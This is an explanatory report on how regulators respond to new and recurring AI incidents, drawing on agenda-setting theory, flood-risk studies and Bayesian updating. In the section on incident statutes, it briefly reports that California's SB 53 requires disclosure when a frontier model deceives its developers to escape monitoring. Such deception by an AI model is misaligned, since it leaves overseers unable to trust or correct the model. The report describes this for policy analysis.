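# How regulators respond to first-of-a-kind and recurring AI incidents

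## What counts as a first-of-a-kind incident, a recurring one and a proportionate response

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or contributes to it. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian; police arrest the wrong man on the strength of a face-recognition match; a chatbot encourages a user in a delusion. Public authorities then have to decide what to do, if anything. A common claim is that they overreact to new kinds of AI harm and ignore familiar failures that keep happening. If that is right, a victim's chance of an official response depends less on the injury than on whether someone else suffered it before. The claim is really four claims:

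1. New harms draw more attention from the press, the public and officials than repeats of known harms.
2. That attention turns into binding action, meaning an official step with legal force, such as a ban, recall, suspension, fine, order or new law.
3. The action costs more than the evidence about the harm warrants.
4. Repetition lowers both attention and action, so known harms go on without an adequate response.

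Public attention, regulatory action and proportionality do not always go together. A legislature can hold hearings on a shocking event and pass nothing. An agency can be right to suspend a product the day after a first injury. When a type of accident recurs, newspapers can lose interest while the responsible agency keeps ordering recalls. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a conference talk on how crises change regulation, noted that some crises bring little or only cosmetic change, and that some new rules arrive without any crisis.

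### Incident, hazard and near miss

Definitions usually start with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property (including money), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms.

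A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a car swerving into an oncoming lane that happens to be empty. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, a category that also includes dangerous conditions under which nothing has gone wrong yet. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, instead treats a near harm as an incident, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also treats a near harm as an incident, but found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

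*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main statutes on incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of harm that has already happened, within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable ("frontier") models, also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. Most near misses therefore fall outside these duties, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them, unlike in mature high-risk industries, so officials may think an incident is unprecedented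 when it is only the first of its kind to hurt somebody.

### Who the regulators are

At least four kinds of public body respond to AI incidents, and their powers differ. Safety agencies, such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can order recalls. Data-protection authorities enforce privacy law, which in Europe also restricts fully automated decisions. Courts award damages, issue injunctions and punish lawyers or companies that come before them. Legislatures write new law, which is usually the slowest response and the hardest to undo.

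One of these bodies may neglect a harm that another deals with often. Someone who looks only for new statutes will wrongly conclude that governments ignore a recurring failure that courts handle every week. Incident reports are also scattered. Under the EU's AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, with no mandate to consolidate them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There is little evidence on whether incidents trigger existing duties, and earlier research had rarely checked this, according to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026).

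### Three senses of "first"

An incident can be new because the harm itself is new. This is rare, since most AI harms are injuries, frauds, libels or acts of discrimination that people suffered long before computers. The deceptive model in California's statute is a better candidate for a new harm, because older consumer products offer no close counterpart. When a harm is new, nobody has a base rate for it, and a burdensome temporary measure may be reasonable because the worst case is unknown.

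More often, a new cause produces a familiar harm. In 2024 the press reported that fraudsters had used AI-generated likenesses of a company's staff to obtain $25.6 million. Fraud was already illegal and governments had centuries of experience with it, but they did not know whether the new method would make it much cheaper or more common. Officials who treat such a case as wholly unprecedented ignore useful evidence, but they may miss a change in scale if they treat it as ordinary fraud.

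An incident can also be "first" only because most people had not heard of the earlier ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that, according to a "study", such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The practice was at least two years old by then.

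A first-of-a-kind incident is the first publicly known case of a type of harm, or of a known harm with a new kind of cause. It need not have become a focusing event, which is political scientists' term for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers discover together. To test fairly whether first incidents attract attention, researchers need to identify them by date from court files, agency records and databases before looking at the coverage. If researchers choose incidents by how well people remember them, they will find that first incidents attract attention because they selected the ones that did.

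### When an incident counts as recurring

A recurring incident is another case of a type of harm that is already publicly known. The closest formal term is "variant", which McGregor and colleagues introduced for the AI Incident Database, meaning an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Their example is a face-recognition system at a military checkpoint that repeatedly misidentifies people. The causes, the harm and the affected population are the same each time, and editors could never write up every case by hand, so McGregor and colleagues proposed collecting the repeats under the original entry.

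That is sensible for record-keeping but too narrow for judging regulators. If police in two cities wrongly arrest people on the basis of two vendors' face-recognition software, the second arrest does not count as a variant, yet any police chief should recognise the problem. If incident types are defined too narrowly, every new chatbot produces a first-of-a-kind incident, and if they are defined too broadly, almost nothing counts as new. A researcher has to fix the categories before looking at what officials did, or will end up adjusting them to fit the conclusion.

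The official paperwork gives little help in identifying recurring incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeats of one failure make one incident or many as an open problem. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for an international report form, including the date of first known occurrence, but no field for whether the same failure has happened before. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the term "standing conditions" for harms that have no separate occurrences to count, such as psychological harm spread thinly across millions of chatbot conversations.

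Abraham and colleagues replace the two-way split between new and recurring with six phases borrowed from epidemiology:

- no evidenced occurrence;
- rare occurrence;
- rapid expansion without effective controls;
- endemic and unmitigated;
- endemic and mitigated;
- rare and mitigated.

Distinguishing the two endemic phases is useful because harm that continues at a low, contained rate may be a sign that routine regulation works, while the same number of incidents in a smaller industry may be a sign of neglect.

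### What a government can do

Wiener's list of responses to a crisis runs from mild to drastic. A government can replace the people in charge; gather more information through monitoring, assessment or disclosure; hand part of the job to private actors such as insurers; tighten standards; raise penalties and liability; merge, split or create agencies; fund research into safer technology; or use economic incentives. For AI, the list should also include temporary suspension, which an agency can impose quickly and lift later. Only some of these responses are binding. A new monitoring programme may be the right response to a single ambiguous event, but a count of bans and fines would leave it out.

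It is fairly easy to identify which response occurred, but much harder to decide whether it fitted the harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies real responses to AI incidents. Two codings of the same 300 items agreed about 99 per cent of the time on whether courts or police had intervened, and about as often on whether there had been a regulatory or legal mandate.

### Overreaction and underreaction

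Most of the vocabulary comes from Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He calls a policy disproportionate when its costs do not fit its benefits or its means do not fit its ends. An overreaction imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction yields a smaller net benefit than an available alternative would have. His earlier article, *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), described underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all.

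To illustrate the definitions, suppose a software fault in a delivery robot injures people and officials have four options, with costs and avoided harm measured in millions of euros.

| Response | Cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mandatory software fix | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Fix plus yearly outside audit | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Ban | 14 | 12 | −2 |

The ban is an overreaction and the warning is an underreaction. The audit is harder to classify. It adds 4 million in cost to avoid 1 million more in harm, but the package still has a net benefit and so does not meet Maor's definition of overreaction. The claim about AI regulators requires a stricter standard, under which a response is an overreaction if it costs more than the evidence at the time warranted. The ban also does worse than the fix, so on a literal reading it would count as an underreaction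 too. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by specifying that an underreaction is weaker or narrower than the risk warrants.

A disproportionate response may be deliberate. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected leaders sometimes overreact on purpose to please voters and claim credit, and underreact on purpose to avoid blame, which can set up a deliberate overreaction later. He also thinks deliberate overreaction sometimes works, as when central banks committed to lend freely during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. To show that officials chose to overreact, he says, a researcher needs evidence that they saw the policy as disproportionate, set it at a level likely to be so, and debated it carefully. Such evidence is hard to get, and the size of a response alone doesn't show whether officials panicked or acted deliberately.

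### Three ways to measure proportion

The most direct way to judge whether a response is proportionate is to compare its costs with the harm it avoids. This follows the definitions, but it depends on estimating what would have happened without the response and putting a price on things like humiliation or a wrongful arrest. The costs must also include any harm the response causes, which reviewers tend to forget. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 articles in which the *BMJ*, a medical journal, looked back at Covid-19 policy in three countries. Mentions of harm from the policies themselves took up less than 1 per cent of the text, and no article included a cost-benefit analysis. This does not show that lockdowns were excessive, but a review that looks only for underreaction cannot detect overreaction.

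A second measure, action per unit of harm, divides the number of binding actions by the number of deaths, injuries or incidents, and compares the result for new and recurring harms. It needs no prices and suits large datasets, but it makes the response to new harms look stronger than the response to recurring ones. If an agency issues a rule after the first injury and the rule stays in force through the next 99, the first injury scores one action and the others score none, even though the rule protects people throughout. A count also gives a small fine the same weight as a national ban.

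Incident counts are also an unreliable denominator for judging whether a response is proportionate. Abraham and colleagues explain that raw counts mix how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the system, and how readily anyone reports the harm. If crashes double from 10 to 20 while distance driven rises from 1 million to 10 million miles, the crash rate has fallen by four fifths, and a regulator may be right to do nothing new. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* likewise notes that incident counts don't distinguish more harmful systems from more widely deployed ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour acute, legally visible and alarming events over slow harms such as dependency. A slow harm can therefore seem to get plenty of action per recorded case because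 so few of its cases are recorded.

A third measure of whether a response was proportionate is whether it was later reversed. If a government lifts a ban within months or a court strikes down an order, the step may have gone too far. Reversals are convenient evidence because they are dated and documented, but they are easy to misread. Within a month of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the US Congress set aside $700 billion to rescue the banks, and it later cut the sum to $475 billion. Maor treats the cut as calibration once the banks and the economy had stabilised. Similarly, a suspension that ends when the company fixes the fault has achieved its purpose. An excessive rule can also survive for decades because nobody bothers to repeal it. If regulators later tighten a rule, their first response may have been too weak, but the change may instead reflect new evidence.

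### Keeping hindsight out

With all three measures, it is easy to judge a decision by how things turned out. Suppose a new type of AI failure has a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 million euros of further harm, and a suspension costing 5 million euros would remove the danger. The expected harm is 10 million euros, so the suspension is worth its cost. Yet nine times out of ten there would have been no further harm, so the suspension would look like a waste of money and doing nothing would look wise. A successful suspension also prevents the harm that would have shown it was justified. This problem is worst for first-of-a-kind incidents, because that is where officials know least about the risk when they have to decide.

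Whether a response was proportionate should depend on what the evidence supported on the day of the decision, including which cases were public, how widely people used the system, and what experts then estimated. That evidence also has to cover what the regulator could easily have obtained, such as near-miss reports or usage figures from the company. Otherwise, an agency could avoid being judged to have underreacted by not looking for evidence.

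Two careful people can agree on every number in a case and still disagree over whether a suspension was excessive, because one of them would give up more for safety while the facts are unclear. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* contrasts the European Commission, which requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, with the Wingspread Statement, a version of the precautionary principle that has no such requirement. In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, which makes overreaction partly a matter of interpretation.

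## What theories of public attention predict

Since the 1970s political scientists have tried to explain why governments act on some problems and leave others alone. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and none of it concerns AI, but it suggests a mechanism behind the common claim that regulators respond more to new kinds of incidents than to recurring ones. Legislators, journalists and voters can follow only a few issues at a time, so a shocking new event pushes older problems aside. The theories disagree about what happens next, especially about whether a recurring problem gradually loses or gains the government's attention.

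### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, noticed that American concern about the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that public interest has a rhythm of its own, the issue-attention cycle, with five stages that almost always come in the same order:

1. Pre-problem: a bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice.
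2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events, such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, alert the public, and people believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that the arrangements causing the problem benefit many of them.
4. Decline: some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored, while another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
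5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs's issue-attention cycle describes public attention to an issue, which may include hundreds of incidents. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than when the public becomes interested. The AI incident that alarms the public may therefore come long after the first, as with the deepfake fraud that made headlines after at least two years of such cases.

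Problems that go through the cycle tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Wrongful arrests based on face recognition fit well. They happen to few people, the police value the software, and news stories about later arrests are much the same as those about earlier ones. Mass unemployment caused by AI would not fit, because too many people would feel the harm directly for public interest to fade.

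Downs wrote that institutions created during the alarmed phase of the cycle "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a 1960s War on Poverty agency that was still running successful programmes in 1972, though with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. He expected a problem that had once been prominent to receive more effort, on average, than one the public had never discovered. On his account, repeated AI failures would lose the public's interest but keep some official attention.

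Downs based all this on his impression of a single issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it across policy areas, using changes in US federal organisations to measure government activity. Activity rose and fell in cycles, at different times in different areas, and peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. Sometimes nothing followed the creation of a new organisation, but more typically the government later replaced it with another. So officials often kept working on a problem after public concern had peaked. It is harder to say how well they worked, since a successor agency may be stronger or may only have a new name. The measure also leaves out recalls, fines and court rulings, which make up much of the official response to AI incidents.

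### Kingdon's three streams

For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream consists of party control, the positions of interest groups, and officials' sense of the national mood. A policy window opens briefly when advocates can join a problem to an available proposal while the politics favour it.

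Officials learn of problems from indicators, from feedback on existing programmes and from focusing events. An indicator is a statistic, such as a monthly injury count, that reveals a problem gradually. Kingdon thought that people often don't act on indicators until a focusing event, such as a crisis or disaster, draws attention to the problem. In his example, a plane crash gets more attention than many scattered car crashes because it kills more people in one place, although flying is safer than driving.

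Plane crashes were already familiar when Kingdon did his interviews, but they stood out because the deaths came all at once. This complicates the claim about AI, because a first-of-a-kind incident that attracts attention is often dramatic as well as new. A robotaxi crash that killed five people would probably make the news even if it were the twentieth such crash, while the first person to lose savings to a flawed chatbot answer might get no coverage. A fair test has to compare new and repeated incidents that did similar harm in similarly visible ways.

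Kingdon also thought that a focusing event needs an "accompaniment", meaning ideas already in circulation. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, illustrates this with the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act before any commission had investigated them, and many of its provisions, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years. The hijackers had carried simple weapons through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits that did not lock. Congress legislated on both weaknesses, but the debate on aviation security also covered many older ideas, from bomb detection to controls on airport workers.

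An institution's response also depends on its powers. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, the press and Congress blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and too little funding for prevention programmes. The laws that followed dealt mainly with harsher penalties and funding for school security. Birkland argues that the Constitution and local control of schools left Congress little else to do.

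If AI policy works the same way, the law that follows a first incident will depend heavily on which bills advocates had already drafted and what the responding body is allowed to do. Such a law could be broad and expensive and still miss the cause of the incident. That would fit the claim that new harms provoke overreaction, but the reason would be opportunism or limited powers, not necessarily officials misjudging the risk.

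Attention can also fail to produce policy. Galanis and colleagues (2026) built an economic model in which a climate disaster makes people take the risk more seriously but also destroys output and requires spending on reconstruction. If the loss of resources outweighs the added concern, the government does less to prevent the next disaster. The result is theoretical, and few AI incidents so far have strained a national budget. But a small regulator might face a similar shortage if investigating one accident occupied the staff who would otherwise have written the rules.

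### Birkland's test of four kinds of disaster

Kingdon's focusing events included symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers, which made the concept hard to test. Thomas Birkland, now at North Carolina State University, narrowed it in 1997. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper he co-wrote, set out his definition, a potential focusing event must be:

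- sudden;
- relatively rare;
- harmful, or a sign of possible future harm;
- concentrated, actually or potentially, in one area or community of interest;
- news to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

He wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get. This makes the theory testable, since a researcher can list every event that meets the criteria and then count how many changed anything.

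A robotaxi hitting a pedestrian meets all five criteria. Psychological harm from chatbots meets few of them, because it builds up over months, is scattered among users, and may show up in the company's records well before the public hears of it. Near misses can qualify as signs of future harm, but only if the public learns of them.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. His model explained changes in congressional attention by five factors: media coverage, deaths and damage, the number of people an event might affect, how much people mobilised to speak about the issue, and attitudes towards existing policy (listed in his 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*). He also recorded who testified to congressional committees, whether they named a particular disaster, and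 what they talked about.

The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses who mentioned a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who did not talked mainly about the national programme to reduce earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they mentioned a particular hurricane. Earthquake policy had advocates for prevention even when no recent disaster was under discussion.

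Birkland gives several reasons for the difference. Seismologists and engineers formed a large professional community that pressed for a national programme, while the hurricane community was small. Earthquakes come without warning, which increases dread and the motive to prevent damage, whereas people can prepare for a hurricane or leave. Many large earthquakes struck one state, California, while the effects of hurricanes were more scattered. Voters also accept stronger buildings more readily than the land-use restrictions that hurricane safety requires. Congress created an earthquake programme in 1977 but no equivalent for wind until 2004, and Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as the major earthquakes had.

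California's response to earthquakes fits poorly with the idea that governments react to the first event and ignore the repeats. After the 1906 earthquake, local boosters largely denied the danger, and the main achievement Birkland lists is the founding of a scientific society. After the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake there was more denial, but also some local recognition that building codes had to change. The state required safer school buildings after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and the 1971 San Fernando earthquake led to laws on hospitals and on building near faults. California passed two laws in 1986, after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. The response grew stronger with repetition as experts organised and built on earlier laws. Some of the connections between earthquakes and laws are weak, though. Birkland links the 1977 federal law to several earthquakes, one of them 13 years earlier,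 and California has so many earthquakes that almost any safety law will come after one.

In the other two fields, an accident's effect depended on how visible the harm was and on the existing politics. Birkland found that after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, environmental groups testified more often and named specific spills, while oil companies testified less and spoke of spills in general terms. Congress then passed a law that had been stuck for fourteen years. Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was keen to testify about it and presented it as proof that backup systems worked. The politics of nuclear power were already polarised, and the accident had less concrete results.

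After an accident with visible victims, an AI company has reason to talk about safety in general. If its system shut down in time, it has reason to publicize that. Birkland studied only four fields, all in one country, so his work cannot establish how often such tactics succeed. He has since called his early account too mechanistic, because he had assumed that an event makes its causes clear and had measured how much people talked about disasters without studying what they said.

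### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at the longer history of a policy area. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, takes its name from an account of evolution in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In the quiet periods of policy, a small group of officials, specialists and companies runs an area with minor adjustments, helped by a favourable public image of its work. Specialists can handle many such areas in parallel, but a national legislature takes up only a few at a time. When it does take up an issue, its attention is usually critical. The favourable image suffers, new committees and agencies get involved, and policy can change sharply. In their summary in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the theory's founders stress that the same institutions produce both the many small adjustments and the occasional radical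 departures.

Baumgartner and Jones use nuclear power as one of their cases. The public once saw it as a source of cheap and abundant energy, and a closed circle dominated by the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress oversaw it. By the mid-1970s the public associated it with risk, and several committees and a new regulator had taken over. Baumgartner and Jones found that the old arrangement had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Someone who attributed each AI law to the most famous incident before it could make the same mistake.

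The theory offers another explanation for sudden, severe responses. If a regulator adjusts too little for ten years while evidence of harm accumulates, then imposes strict rules after one shocking case, the rules may be excessive for that case but reasonable given the evidence from all ten years. Repeated AI failures may likewise get many small official responses during a quiet period.

### Repeated events and slow harms

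Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes rarity, which suggests that an event loses power when it becomes common. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, argued that rarity matters less than accumulation, because repeated events make an ambiguous problem easier to handle. The study examined when US states adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land, using indices of disasters in the ten years before each change. The results supported the usual view that a single focusing event can trigger change, and exploratory findings suggested that events accumulated over the preceding three years matter as well. DeLeo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which is a stronger claim than O'Donovan's own conclusion.

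In Kingdon's transport interviews, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. A second crash so soon after the first can make an apparent fluke look like a trend. If that holds for AI, the second or third case of a harm could matter more than the first, provided it comes soon enough.

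Downs and Birkland both expect public attention to fade, in Birkland's account usually within a couple of years, and both expect new institutions to survive. This makes them closer than DeLeo and colleagues suggest when they contrast the two on the ground that Birkland thinks events can produce lasting changes in law and institutions. They differ more over results, since Downs thought that problems leave the public eye largely unsolved, while Birkland found cases such as the oil-spill law in which policy changed substantially.

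Slow harms may never produce a focusing event, but they can reach officials through indicators. Public health works this way, as case counts rise and experts notice before the public does. DeLeo and colleagues argue that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and they classify outbreaks by how fast cases accumulate and how long the outbreak lasts:

- Slow and short, like the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: US policymakers mostly took little notice.
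- Slow and long, like avian influenza: officials had time to prepare, and they revised emergency plans and vaccine liability law.
- Fast and short, like SARS in 2003: attention rose sharply, but the authors expect little lasting learning.
- Fast and long, like Covid-19: the counts merged into what people treated as a single event, and milestones such as 100,000 deaths drew more notice than individual cases.

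A statistical analysis of disease outbreaks since 1995 links some of the larger ones to more discussion in Congress, but that attention did not guarantee efforts to prevent new outbreaks. Congress passed eleven Covid-19 laws between March and August 2020, and none aimed to prevent a similar crisis. The researchers, writing during the pandemic, expected reform once it receded.

Health agencies count cases using agreed definitions. No comparable count exists for AI harms, so officials may not come to see a slowly building harm as a problem, even if the total injury is large.

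### The first AI harm and the hundredth

Each theory gives a somewhat different forecast for the first publicly known AI harm of some type and for the hundredth.

| Theory | First harm | Hundredth harm |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Alarm and hope of a quick fix, if the press takes up the story | Little public interest, but agencies set up during the alarm still at work |
| Kingdon | New law only if a proposal is ready and the politics favour it | New law if a worsening statistic or a change of government reopens the window |
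| Birkland | Wide attention if the harm is sudden, concentrated and public | Less attention, though organised experts can use the case to extend earlier law |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Minor adjustment by existing agencies, unless the case damages the technology's image | More minor adjustments, or a sharp change if discontent has built up |
| O'Donovan | Possible trigger for a new policy | Greater chance of a new policy if many cases fell within the past three years |
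| DeLeo and colleagues | Little notice if the harm is slow | Notice when a published count rises quickly or passes a milestone |

The theories mostly agree about the first harm. It can attract a great deal of attention, but whether binding action follows depends on conditions that have little to do with the victim's injury. None of the theories predicts that the action will cost more than the evidence warrants, because they explain when governments act and seldom cover what the action costs.

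The theories differ more about the hundredth incident. Suppose police in one country wrongly arrest a hundred people over ten years because of faulty face-recognition matches. If the arrests are spread evenly across many cities, Downs would expect the public to lose interest long before the last one, and O'Donovan's findings give no particular reason to expect a new law. If thirty of them happen in one state within three years, O'Donovan's findings suggest that state is the most likely to act, and Birkland's work on earthquakes suggests it will do more if lawyers and engineers there have already organised around the issue. On DeLeo and colleagues' account, a city that publishes a yearly count of wrongful matches could face pressure even if no single arrest becomes famous.

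## How people revise their estimate of a risk after one event

The theories of public attention explain when people notice a harm, but not how likely they think it is to happen again. Which response looks sensible depends largely on that estimate. If one incident convinces officials that an AI harm is ten times likelier than the evidence suggests, they will probably spend too much on preventing it. They may miss a growing danger if they don't raise their estimate after the tenth similar incident.

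### The virgin-risk conjecture

Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, proposed something close to the common claim about AI regulators, though they were writing about extreme events in general. They sorted risks by whether such an event has happened and whether people have it in mind:

- Virgin risks have not happened and nobody has thought of them. For most people, a car crashing into the living room is one.
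- Contemplated risks have not happened, but people recognise them, as Americans did avian flu pandemics in 2010.
- Experienced risks have happened and people think about them, like minor car accidents.
- Neglected risks have happened but people have forgotten them, like the asteroid that exploded over Siberia a century ago.

One conjecture is that when a virgin risk (one people have not experienced before) occurs, they overestimate the chance that it will soon happen again, and that when an experienced risk occurs, they raise their estimate too little.

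People tend to give more weight to a change between impossible and possible than to an equal change in the chance of something already possible. In a thought experiment about Russian roulette, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to remove one of two, although either removal cuts the chance of death by one in six. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The first case makes an event easy to imagine, while the third adds little. People may also wrongly assume that a risk they have experienced has a long record and comes from a well-understood system.

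In an illustration by Kousky and colleagues, an unforeseen event should raise the estimated risk from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, but they would expect people to raise it to something like 5 per cent. Although that is five times too high, a rational observer would still have raised the estimate a hundredfold. A large increase after a first incident therefore does not prove overreaction.

Many first AI incidents don't involve virgin risks. People were talking about self-driving cars killing pedestrians long before one did, so that was a contemplated risk, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

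### House prices after floods

The main evidence comes from St Louis County, Missouri, where the Missouri and Mississippi rivers flooded in 1993. *Learning from Extreme Events* (Kousky, 2010) used every sale of a single-family house there from 1979 to 2006 to see how the flood changed prices. In the 100-year floodplain, where floods have roughly a 1 per cent chance each year, national rules required disclosure of the risk and flood insurance for owners with a mortgage. Kousky and colleagues treat floods there as an experienced risk. The 500-year floodplain had no such rules and no recent floods, so they treat floods there as a virgin risk. After 1993, prices in the 500-year floodplain fell by 2 to 5 per cent on average, whether or not the house had flooded, while prices in the 100-year floodplain hardly moved.

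They argue that buyers in the 100-year floodplain should have revised their estimates of the risk too. Two centuries of records are not enough to estimate precisely the probability of a flood expected about once a century. Changes to the rivers and new building had made floods more likely, and the 1993 flood was much more severe than any before it.

The study concerns homeowners, who lack the staff, records and legal duties that regulators have. Legislators' responses to rare deaths need separate evidence from bills and laws. The results also support the conjecture less than they appear to. A fall of 2 to 5 per cent suggests that buyers in the 500-year floodplain took the flood seriously, but there is no way to tell whether they overreacted without an estimate of the correct fall. In the 100-year floodplain, prices may already have reflected the risk, and insurance may have covered much of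 the loss. Kousky also found that prices of all homes in towns on the rivers fell by 6 to 10 per cent. If that fall came on top of the floodplain effects, buyers in the 100-year floodplain did react to the flood, but prices there fell no more than prices on higher ground nearby.

Later studies of property markets give the conjecture mixed support. *Flood Risk Perception in the Housing Market* (Hennighausen and Suter, 2020) found that after a severe flood in Colorado, flooded homes inside the 100-year floodplain lost value, while homes there that the water missed gained value by comparison. Buyers may have taken false comfort from the near miss, or learned which plots lay higher than the flood maps implied. The Wharton Risk Center's *Seeing is Believing* likewise reports that only flooded homes lost value, and that the loss disappeared after about six years.

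Repeated disasters in the same place are a better test. According to a column in The Journal, an Irish news site, one study of wildfires found that a second fire cut house prices by a further 23 per cent. Four large tornadoes hit Moore, Oklahoma, between 1999 and 2013, and *The Effects of Tornadoes on Housing Prices in Moore, Oklahoma* (Cho, Whitacre and Rhoades, 2022) estimates that prices fell by 2 to 5 per cent in the first year after a tornado. In Arkansas, where the state paid part of the cost of tornado shelters, *Extreme Weather* describes a relatively large but short-lived and mostly local burst of investment after each tornado. People in both states already had experience of tornadoes and still responded to new ones, but the response faded quickly, which could leave them neglecting the risk again a few years later.

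### How much one event should change an estimate

Bayes' rule describes how a careful observer would revise her estimate. It combines what she believed beforehand, called the prior, with the new evidence, and weights each by how much information it contains. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, she can write her prior as an imaginary track record of *a* harmful uses and *b* harmless ones, which statisticians call a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Her estimate of the risk per use is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and she updates it by adding the new harmful uses to *a* and the new harmless uses to *b*.

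Suppose an AI system harms one person in 1,000 new uses, and observers had estimated the risk at one in 10,000. How much they should revise that estimate depends on what it was based on.

| Type of harm | Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Beta(0.1, 999.9) | 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 5.5 times as high |
| Familiar, old record fully relevant | Beta(100, 999,900) | 0.0001 | 0.000101 | up 0.9% |
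| Familiar, old record counts for 1% | Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.0001 | 0.00018 | up 82% |

For the new harm, the prior carries about as much information as 1,000 uses, so the 1,000 new uses get half the weight. The counts become 1.1 harmful uses and 1,998.9 harmless ones, which gives a rate of 1.1/2,000, or 0.00055. For the familiar harm, the prior is based on a million uses, so another thousand barely change the estimate. At a million uses a year, the first observer should now expect 550 cases instead of 100, and the second should expect 101. It is therefore rational for them to react very differently to the same event.

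The last row applies if developers have changed the system so much that the old record is nearly worthless. Suppose each of four more batches of 1,000 uses brings another case. An observer who still gives the old record full weight has now raised her estimate by 4.5 per cent in total, while one who gives it 1 per cent of that weight has quadrupled hers, to 0.0004. Companies often replace the model behind an AI product, so a regulator who relies on a long record may be judging a system that no longer exists. Repeated failures of a changing technology therefore justify a substantial change in the estimate, even when the type of harm is an old one.

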